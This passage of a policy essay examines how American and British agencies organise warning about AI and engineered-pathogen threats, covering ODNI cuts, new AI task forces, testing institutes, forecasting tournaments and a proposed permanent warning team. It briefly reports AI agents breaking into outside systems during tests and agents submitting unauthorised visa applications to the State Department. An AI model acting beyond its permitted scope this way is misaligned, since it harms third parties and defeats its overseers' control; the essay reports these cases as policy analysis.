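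Senator Michael Bennet raised this in July 2026, when Jay Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, was awaiting confirmation as Gabbard's successor. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, Bennet asked Clayton to restore the council, appoint a qualified chairperson and recruit the senior officers who lead its work on each subject. If Clayton refused, Bennet wanted to know how the council could do its job at its "present depleted staffing levels". Clayton replied that he did not yet know the details and would review the council's composition and effectiveness.

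Bennet also asked Clayton to reverse the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which had studied technology, economics and population. Clayton promised to keep reviewing ODNI's effectiveness, but neither of his answers committed him to restoring anything. A nominee has good reason to avoid making promises about an organisation before joining it, and Bennet is a Democrat questioning a Republican president's choice. Still, Clayton did not dispute that the council was short of people. If it was, ODNI had moved the biosecurity work to an office with little capacity to take it on.

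The fact sheet also argued that acting on global health problems is not ODNI's job. That is reasonable for vaccination or hospital care, but health agencies don't collect intelligence on foreign weapons laboratories. Some medical intelligence remained after the closure because NCMI, which gave the best early warning of COVID-19, was never part of the centre. But NCMI had little influence over what other agencies collected, and an office inside ODNI would have been better placed to press them.

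The cost-loss rule gives a rough estimate of how much the centre had to prevent to justify its $29 million a year. The experts surveyed in 2025 put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. If such an epidemic did $100 billion of damage (an invented figure), the expected loss would be $300 million a year, and the centre would pay for itself by reducing that loss by about a tenth. ODNI did not estimate how much loss the centre prevented. The centre's defenders would also struggle to estimate it, because a prevented epidemic leaves little evidence.

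### The charge of partisanship

Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report and concluded that it broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. The fact sheet includes the objection that this agenda "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities", but it does not quote the draft or name the standards.

A forecast that contradicts the president may be badly argued, but the contradiction doesn't show that it is. Clayton himself told the senators that intelligence should be "independent of political considerations". If a president gave priority to building AI quickly, and analysts thought this raised the chance of losing control of it, he would need to hear their forecast because it conflicted with his priority.

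Long-range forecasts are nonetheless unusually open to bias because nobody can yet check a claim about 2045 against events. A drafter's politics can shape the choice of scenarios without anyone being able to prove an error. Bennet's questions did not answer the complaint of bias. Publishing the draft with ODNI's objections would have let outsiders judge for themselves.

ODNI also said the group had neglected its purpose. The *Global Trends* series gives that charge some support. For example, the 2008 edition's passage on a respiratory pandemic gave officials little they could act on. ODNI ended the series, though a reader who wanted better long-range warning could see this weakness as a reason to reform it instead.

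The change at IARPA may matter more in the long run. Gabbard told the agency to fund solutions to near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". That description fits any research on a weapon that does not yet exist. IARPA's FELIX tools for detecting engineered DNA took years to develop, so a government that started work only after an attack would not have them in time. It is still sensible to ask research managers to name a user and a date, because they can always claim that a failed project will be useful one day. But nobody can name either for the threats that need the longest preparation, so this requirement could rule out research on them.

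### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

Without *Global Trends*, the IC's main regular public forecast is the Annual Threat Assessment, which covers a much shorter period. Its introduction, quoted in Liberty Nation News' *2026 annual threat assessment released* (2026), limits it to serious threats "primarily during the next year", though it includes some cases in which attention now could head off a greater danger later.

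ODNI released its 2026 threat assessment on 18 March. Its three parts cover the American homeland, technological challenges and other threats (Wang, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, 2026). The second part deals mainly with AI and quantum computing. The foreword warns against assuming that every problem in the world threatens the United States equally. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a major subtheme and notes that the assessment leaves out disinformation.

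Gabbard summarised the findings for senators the same day. The spoken version is in Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, and the prepared text is in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

On AI, she called China the most capable competitor. She said AI could help design weapons, had already influenced targeting in recent wars, and would probably speed up cyber attacks. Her one example was a data-extortion operation in August 2025 in which the attackers used an AI tool.

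She said it would be critical for humans to stay in control of AI and of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Her statement covers both autonomous weapons and loss of control, but it is advice rather than an estimate. It gives no probability, date or indicator that would tell an official which laboratory to contact or what to ask. Within weeks, AI agents had begun breaking into outside systems during tests.

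She told the senators that the threat from chemical and biological warfare capabilities "continues to grow". Her prepared text also said that North Korea might use such weapons in a war or a clandestine attack and that diseases from Africa threatened to spread, but she left out both points when she spoke, perhaps to save time. Neither version mentions AI-assisted pathogens.

The same statement shows that the IC can forecast further ahead when the threat can be counted. Gabbard said the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Analysts can estimate missile numbers from factories, tests and known designs. An equally specific forecast about AI would need information held by companies, such as test results and records of how their agents behave.

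### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

In the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to look further ahead on AI. The committee's terms are in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

The committee must forecast how AI models and related technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, will develop. It must also assess how American adversaries might develop and use such systems, propose defences, and write policy for the Pentagon's own use of them, including ways for people to override a system. This work is close to a net assessment of AI, since it covers both the United States and its adversaries over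 several time horizons.

The law names 13 officials as members of the committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It ends on 31 December 2027.

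Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed. No meeting or document appears to have become public since. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee's creation or meetings. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

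The committee has influential members, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy members might delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. If the committee started on time and met only as often as the law requires, it would meet about four times before its report is due. Meanwhile, its subject is changing quickly. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, that length will grow about tenfold between the law's signing and the report's deadline.

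Such posts can be hard to fill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed another Pentagon office, which has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. The Pentagon office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

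The committee may also find it hard to contradict its own department, because its members work for a secretary who has already taken a position on AI risk. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. He may be right about some military uses, but Congress asked the committee to weigh those risks as part of its work.

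Some members of Congress wanted a more permanent arrangement. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would make preparing for AGI a standing duty of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, although that officer's main job is to put AI into use.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Clayton in charge. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not mean that the Force studies only systems more capable than people. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the Force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations.

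Unlike the Pentagon committee, the Force has certainly met. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had formally adopted its charter, which it did at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started the 120 days it has to report, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, the deadline would be 1 February. Either way, the report is due within two weeks of the Pentagon committee's.

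Its four leaders already have demanding jobs. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August, is not an AI researcher. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives the backgrounds of his three vice chairs. Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, was an executive at Uber. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andrew Ferguson is a lawyer who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

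The leaders have divided the work among themselves. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists a committee under Michael on reporting and response, one under Kupor on critical infrastructure and one under Ferguson on law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will oversee the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. The Force has also commissioned a risk study from the president's council of science advisers. The investor David Sacks, a co-chair of the council, will lead the study, which will cover cyber security and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models.

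Michael's committee has the clearest warning function. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force will develop ways for AI laboratories to give the government "early warnings" of hacks and other problems. These warnings could supply evidence that intelligence agencies can seldom collect from American companies, if the companies notice problems and report them promptly.

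By late November the Force had published no known findings or rules. Its leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The White House had released an account of the first meeting, which discussed no new laws or rules. On 17 October Clayton said the Force was considering compulsory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

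Other departments have begun organising to work with the Force. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The department's task force includes the FBI, so a warning from an AI company could reach investigators more easily.

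Trump has given the Force the competing tasks of keeping America ahead in AI and examining the risks. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials told the newspaper that the Force would leave most risk management to the industry. Clayton argues that being first makes it easier to deal with the dangers. That could be true of a rival's weapons, but it is less persuasive for accidents at American companies, which rushing may make more likely.

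His two roles also conflict. As Director of National Intelligence, he is supposed to give the president estimates that don't favour any policy, but as head of the Force he recommends policy and oversees the accord with the companies. If his analysts concluded that the accord was failing, they would be criticising a project run by their own director.

### Permanent cells, spread-out analysts and temporary task forces

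The government has staffed this work either with a small permanent cell, with analysts who stayed in their own agencies, or with a temporary task force.

| Model | Expertise | Continuity | Independence | Access to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cell, such as the Office of Net Assessment | Deep but narrow, with contractors filling gaps | Long, until a superior closes it | Good while its patron protects it | Direct, but sometimes to very few people |
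| Analysts in several agencies, such as NCMI | Broad, and close to the evidence | Good, though other priorities can crowd the work out | Varied, since agencies can disagree | Slow, through several layers |
| Temporary task force, such as the Super Intelligence Force | Borrowed | A few months or years | Depends on who its members are | Excellent |

Continuity matters most for threats that give few signs. Suppose an informative sign of such a threat appears at random about once every two years. A task force that lasts 120 days has about a 15% chance of seeing one. The Pentagon committee, if it started on time and lasts its full 21 months, has about a 58% chance. An office that lasted 52 years, as the Office of Net Assessment had by March 2025, would see about 26 on average. Its staff would also have had time to learn which signs usually proved harmless.

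A small permanent office is easy to close. One memo dispersed the Office of Net Assessment, and a single announcement ended the Strategic Futures Group. Analysts spread across agencies are harder to get rid of because no one decision removes them all. But they can lose attention to other subjects, as the CIA's nuclear specialists did in the late 1940s when Berlin took priority over the Soviet bomb. A permanent cell with one subject is harder to divert.

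The agencies have a strong case on expertise. NCMI's medical analysts recognised the danger from Wuhan in January 2020 because they followed disease every day. A dozen generalists in the Pentagon would probably have been slower. But specialists in separate offices can miss connections between their subjects, as the analysts of Berlin and Cuba did in 1962. The same could happen with AI-assisted biology, since a virologist may not know what the newest model can do and a computer scientist may not know which steps in making a virus are hard.

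A task force can bring such people together quickly, but the Super Intelligence Force began with senior officials and asked science advisers for a study. That arrangement is better suited to deciding on reporting rules than to producing a new technical estimate. The force has 120 days, so it will mostly have to collect what others already know.

A body's independence depends more on who can punish it than on how long it lasts. The commission that exposed the Iraq mistakes was temporary and appointed by a president, yet it criticised the intelligence agencies in detail. Its members did not have to go on working for those agencies. The members of the Pentagon committee and the Force, by contrast, are all judging policies that they or their superiors run. Dividing analysts into separate groups does not guarantee independence either. In 2002, the analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons and those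 of its biological weapons both relied on the same source, Curveball.

The task force's greatest strength is its access to senior officials. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth, so a warning would reach people who could act on it the same day. The defence secretary could also read a study from the Office of Net Assessment directly. NCMI had no such route in 2020. But an office that depends on one powerful reader is in danger when that reader is replaced, and its staff may be tempted to write what the reader wants to hear.

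The models can be combined. A permanent cell of a dozen people could keep a list of indicators, record each forecast with a probability, and check years later how often the forecasts were right. Agency specialists would supply most of the evidence, and a task force could meet when an indicator crossed an agreed level. Judging by the Office of Net Assessment's old budget, the cell would cost at most about $20 million a year. Congress could write the cell into law to protect it from sudden closure, but section 1535 shows that a law gives little protection if it provides no staff or money and requires no progress reports.

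A decision on whether to make the Force's work permanent is due early in 2027. Its charter allows the president to extend the work or hand it to an agency when the 120 days end. The National Intelligence Council would be well suited to the analysis, but it would first need the people Bennet asked for. Neither the council nor a quarterly committee is set up to read AI companies' incident reports at night and at weekends, so another body would have to do that.

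## Staffing the work with technical institutes, forecasters and outside scientists

Many of the people who best understand these threats work outside government. A virologist or machine-learning engineer can often earn more and start sooner elsewhere, and may lack a security clearance. Governments have tried to bring in their expertise by setting up technical institutes, running forecasting panels, keeping scientists on call as advisers and paying research organisations for studies.

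### How Britain hires and pays AI specialists

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute's first difficulty was hiring quickly enough. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, whereas civil service posts normally require an open competition. The law allows exceptions, and from 2024 the Commission, which regulates government hiring, tried approving them by type of job instead of one at a time. The institute can now fill a limited number of such posts without open competition if it holds technical and behavioural interviews and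 reports what it has done. The Commission calls the pilot a success and has extended it to other bodies, but gives no figures for the time saved. Exceptions are also meant for fixed periods, so they help more with recruiting specialists than with keeping them.

The AI Security Institute adds a "technical allowance" to the normal salary, and most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. In one advert, the lowest grade listed had a base salary of £39,850 and an allowance of £25,150 to £35,150, so the allowance made up almost half of the highest offer at that grade. By comparison, The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, advertised a security post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465 and required eligibility for Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance.

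Clearances are harder to fix with money. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, and some jobs need no vetting. But the common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten. An engineer who moves from California can therefore test a model long before she can read secret reports about who might misuse it. She may still be useful to intelligence analysts, but only if someone with access to the secrets asks her the right questions. Samuel Goudsmit knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, yet he understood the German papers at Strasbourg better than any cleared officer could.

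Public accounts of how the institute's findings reach the security agencies are vague. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, mentions "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and the careers page promises work with national security experts. These are contacts rather than a procedure, which would specify which agency must be told about a dangerous result and how soon, and would not depend on personal connections.

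The institute also depends on companies for its main material, AI models. It receives several leading models before release and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The new biosecurity programme will depend on companies too. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade body techUK, describes the contribution of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic as model credits and access. If a company withdrew this support after a critical finding, the programme would lose access to the newest models and some of its computing.

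Public money gives the institute some protection. Its annual budget was about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. The same government budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If the unit keeps staff on duty at night, it could read the urgent reports that no American office yet seems equipped to handle.

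### The American testing centre

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre has good formal access to developers' models. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026, when it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none.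 These versions help the centre test whether a model could carry out a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

The centre has a clearer public route to the security agencies than its British counterpart does. Since November 2024 it has chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the National Security Agency, other parts of the Defense Department, ten Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. A weapons scientist from one of those laboratories can help design a test and take the result back to her own agency. The CIA and ODNI were not on that list, though other agencies have joined since.

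The centre's most obvious weakness is money. It received $10 million in 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted them to come to government for "tours of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill would double the budget to $20 million, and that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million.

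CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns left within days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director.

A former employee may still own shares in a company or have friends there, so the worry about Burns had some basis. But a rule against hiring anyone from the leading AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how those companies train their models. The government could instead make recruits sell their shares and keep them away from their old employer's models, so that the centre would lose only part of an expert's time.

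By November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) quotes critics who fear that the administration will soften findings to please the industry. Two anonymous former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Other people said that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, but hospitals and foreign governments get no warning from test results that are kept secret, and outsiders cannot check whether those results are sound.

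### IARPA's forecasting tournament

Forecasting panels are cheaper than institutes, and for many questions their members need no clearance. IARPA tested them from 2011 to 2015 in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five research teams recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of world events, such as a certain leader losing power by a certain date. Each team combined its volunteers' estimates into one forecast per question, and IARPA compared it with the simple average of a control group's estimates.

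IARPA judged accuracy by the Brier score, and a lower average is better. In its simplest form, the score is (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 14% scores about 0.02 if the event does not happen and 0.74 if it does.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project gave some volunteers brief training in probability, let some work in groups, and each year put the most accurate 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". Evidence is weaker for the claim, made in some accounts, that these amateurs also beat professional analysts who could read secret reports. That claim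 rests largely on a comparison with a prediction market inside the IC, which combined its forecasts differently.

The method of combining forecasts mattered a good deal. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result away from 50%. One formula for this last step is pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). If the average forecast p is 70% and a is 2, the combined forecast becomes about 84%. This adjustment makes sense if each forecaster holds different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them, but it is a mistake if they have all read the same source. With the analysts who believed Curveball, for example, the formula would have increased confidence in a wrong judgement.

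Most ACE questions were settled within a year, so forecasters learned from their mistakes and IARPA could tell who was good. Forecasts of rare catastrophes have neither benefit. Even if the outcomes were known, the Brier score would barely penalize a bad estimate of a small risk. If the real risk is 0.3% a year, a forecaster who says 1.5%, five times too high, can expect to score only 0.000144 worse than one who says 0.3%.

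### Specialists and superforecasters on extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the approach on existential risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants worked alone at first, then with others from their own group, and later in teams that mixed superforecasters and specialists.

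The tournament's main report gave these median probabilities for disasters by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Disaster by 2100 | Specialists in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
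| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The two groups gave fairly similar estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe, 0.8% and 3%, but their estimates of the chance that one would kill nearly everybody differed by a factor of a hundred. The catastrophe estimates matter more for most planning, and a health ministry would buy much the same vaccines and masks at either figure.

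The organisers had hoped that months of argument, with prizes, would bring the groups closer to agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in most categories it did not. One reason may be that people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions where staying close to the base rate usually works, but an unprecedented event has no base rate. Waiting would not settle the argument either, because a century without an engineered epidemic would be only about 3.4 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.3% as at 1.5%.

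Short-range questions can be scored, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall. But both had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI models later reached on three tests.

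| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These results favour the specialists by factors of 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. The tests are far from independent, since the same improvement in language models raised all three scores. The combined evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress is therefore probably worth a factor of three or four, not the 17 or so that comes from multiplying the factors. Someone can also be right about how fast AI would improve and wrong about whether it will kill people.

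In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent scores on written tests that its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Raising every expert estimate of danger from AI would not correct for this reliably, because experts have also erred in the other direction. The virologists surveyed for the laboratory trial with novices had expected far more beginners to succeed than did.

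An agency that commissions such a panel should therefore report the two groups' estimates separately, because averaging 1% and 0.01% gives about 0.5%, which hardly anyone on either side believes. The agency should also ask the panel to forecast near-term events that would change the long-range estimate, as the 2025 survey on AI and epidemics did, because those forecasts can be checked.

### Scientists on call: JASON and the National Academies

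JASON is a group of independent American scientists that began advising the government on defence in 1960. Its members keep their university jobs, hold security clearances and spend part of the summer working together on questions that agencies pay them to study. This arrangement lets agencies get scientists' help despite low government pay and slow vetting. A leading physicist who would never take a job at the Pentagon may work with JASON for six weeks a year, and she already has clearance when a new question comes up.

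JASON can study a danger early, as it did in 1997 when it examined what genetic engineering might add to biological weapons, four years before the anthrax letters of 2001 made the subject urgent in Washington. Its work on AI shows the limits of occasional studies. In January 2017 it told the Pentagon that artificial general intelligence drew public attention out of proportion to its size as a field and its success so far. That was a fair description of the research at the time, but an official who relied on the report for the next five years would have missed the rise of large language models. Studies go out of date, so someone has to notice when one needs to be repeated.

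JASON chooses its own members, which keeps sponsors from filling it with sympathetic scientists but exposes it to criticism that it is insular. It still depends on sponsors for money, and in 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its support after the group refused to admit people DARPA had picked. In 2019 another Pentagon office let the main contract lapse, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency stepped in to support the group.

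The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, helped the DIA monitor technology more systematically. *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) proposed that analysts start with a capability that American forces depend on and identify technologies that could defeat it. They would then rank each technology by how easily others could get it, how mature it is and how much damage it could do, and use the ranking to direct intelligence collectors. The report also listed observable signs for its examples, much as Cold War analysts had done for mobilisation.

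With this method, the analyst starts from what the armed forces need, so it suits autonomous drones, which threaten known military equipment. It is less suited to an engineered epidemic, because the analyst may never consider hospitals.

The Academies check their volunteers for conflicts of interest and send drafts to outside reviewers. These steps make their reports easier to trust but slower to produce, a serious drawback for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

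### RAND's assessment for Homeland Security

Congress ordered a broader study in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess dangers over the next 30 years that could set back civilisation or end human life. They gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024) dates the assessment's publication to about the end of October 2024.

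*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, reviews published research on six dangers. RAND undertook to estimate likelihood only "where feasible", and could do so mainly for the dangers that people influence least.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear, though the geological record is incomplete |
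| Asteroid able to devastate a country | About once in 100,000 years | Past impacts and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects |
| Pandemic | Natural ones becoming more frequent | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

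Over the Act's 30 years, the first two rates give a 0.2% chance of a supereruption and a 0.03% chance of such an asteroid. An official who ranked dangers by the quality of their numbers would therefore spend money on volcanoes. Willis and colleagues avoid this by rating the evidence separately from the danger, and by recommending research where the evidence is thin and detailed plans only where it is adequate. They were right not to invent a probability for AI, but officials still have to set budgets, and a wide range with reasons would have helped them more than "deeply uncertain".

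The Act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians and a national exercise to test it, so FEMA had a use for the study's results. But FEMA mostly responds to disasters and helps people recover, and the assessment marks AI as "not applicable" under response and recovery because the ways a disaster might unfold are too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic. Planners can store fuel and practise running hospitals without electricity even if they don't know whether an AI system, an enemy or a solar storm would cause a month-long outage.

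The research team used only unclassified sources, which let the government publish everything but left out whatever the intelligence agencies knew. RAND also has an interest in keeping its sponsor content. In an overview of the centre, RAND credits its success partly to a "deepening partnership" with the department's offices. However, RAND had the assessment peer reviewed, and the text carries a notice that the findings may differ from official opinion. A greater problem is that the assessment was done only once. RAND's list of publications by Henry H. Willis, the lead author, includes a 2025 study that demonstrates a "transparent, repeatable" way to assess how technology affects the ability to develop harmful biological agents. If the method works, the government can run it again each time the technology changes and compare the results.

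### A permanent team of twelve

A small warning team could borrow parts of each of these arrangements. The rough sketch below assumes a team about as large as the Office of Net Assessment was.

| Post | Number | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | Decide what to report, and take it to the customers in person |
| Intelligence analysts with full clearances | 2 | Combine secret reports with the specialists' findings |
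| Machine-learning engineers | 3 | Interpret model tests, agents' records and data on chips |
| Laboratory biologists | 2 | Tell ordinary research and purchases from odd ones |
| Drone and electronics engineer | 1 | Examine wreckage, exercises and software updates |
| Forecasting statistician | 1 | Write questions that can be settled, and keep score |
| Lawyer | 1 | Settle what the team may ask of companies and hold on citizens |
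| Liaison officer | 1 | Keep up contacts with police, health agencies and AI companies |

The six scientists and engineers would serve tours of two or three years, with pay topped up as in Britain, so two or three would leave every year. The analysts, the statistician and the lawyer should be permanent, so that someone remembers why the team dropped a threat in 2028 and what would justify picking it up again. New specialists could start on open material while they waited for clearance. They would declare what they own, sell any shares they hold in AI or biotechnology companies, and stay out of judgements about a recent employer.

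A team of twelve cannot test leading AI models itself. It would depend on CAISSI, which depends on the companies. The team should therefore mark every judgement that rests on evidence a company supplied and could withdraw, and record whether the judgement would hold without that evidence.

Two outside groups would check the team's work. The first would be a forecasting panel of about 40 people, half of them specialists and half forecasters with good records. The second would be about 15 scientists with clearances, who could meet at a few days' notice and would choose their own chair. If each of the twelve staff cost $400,000 a year with overheads, and each forecaster received $5,000 a quarter, the total would be $5.6 million a year before the scientists' fees. With those fees, a secure office and an occasional commissioned study, the cost should still be well below $20 million.

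The team would review its indicators every month and issue forecasts every quarter and whenever an indicator crossed an agreed level. Once a year it would publish its scores on every question it could declassify. With 60 one-year questions a year, it would have 300 results after five years, compared with the 38 that the 2022 tournament produced in about three years. Its customers should set half of the questions, because a team that picks its own can improve its scores by choosing easy ones. Every five years an outside organisation would repeat a broad assessment like RAND's and look for dangers the team had not been watching.

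Forecasts about each threat should have a named customer, an official who can act on them. For engineered pathogens this could be the health official who controls the stockpile of vaccines and masks, and for drones the officer who buys jammers. For AI agents it should be someone with the authority to ask a developer to stop a test. Before the first forecast arrives, each customer would write down a cheap step, an expensive step, and the probability at which he or she would take each. Some officials will refuse, because a written threshold makes it easy to blame them later. The team should then record the refusal and send its forecasts to that official's superior as well.
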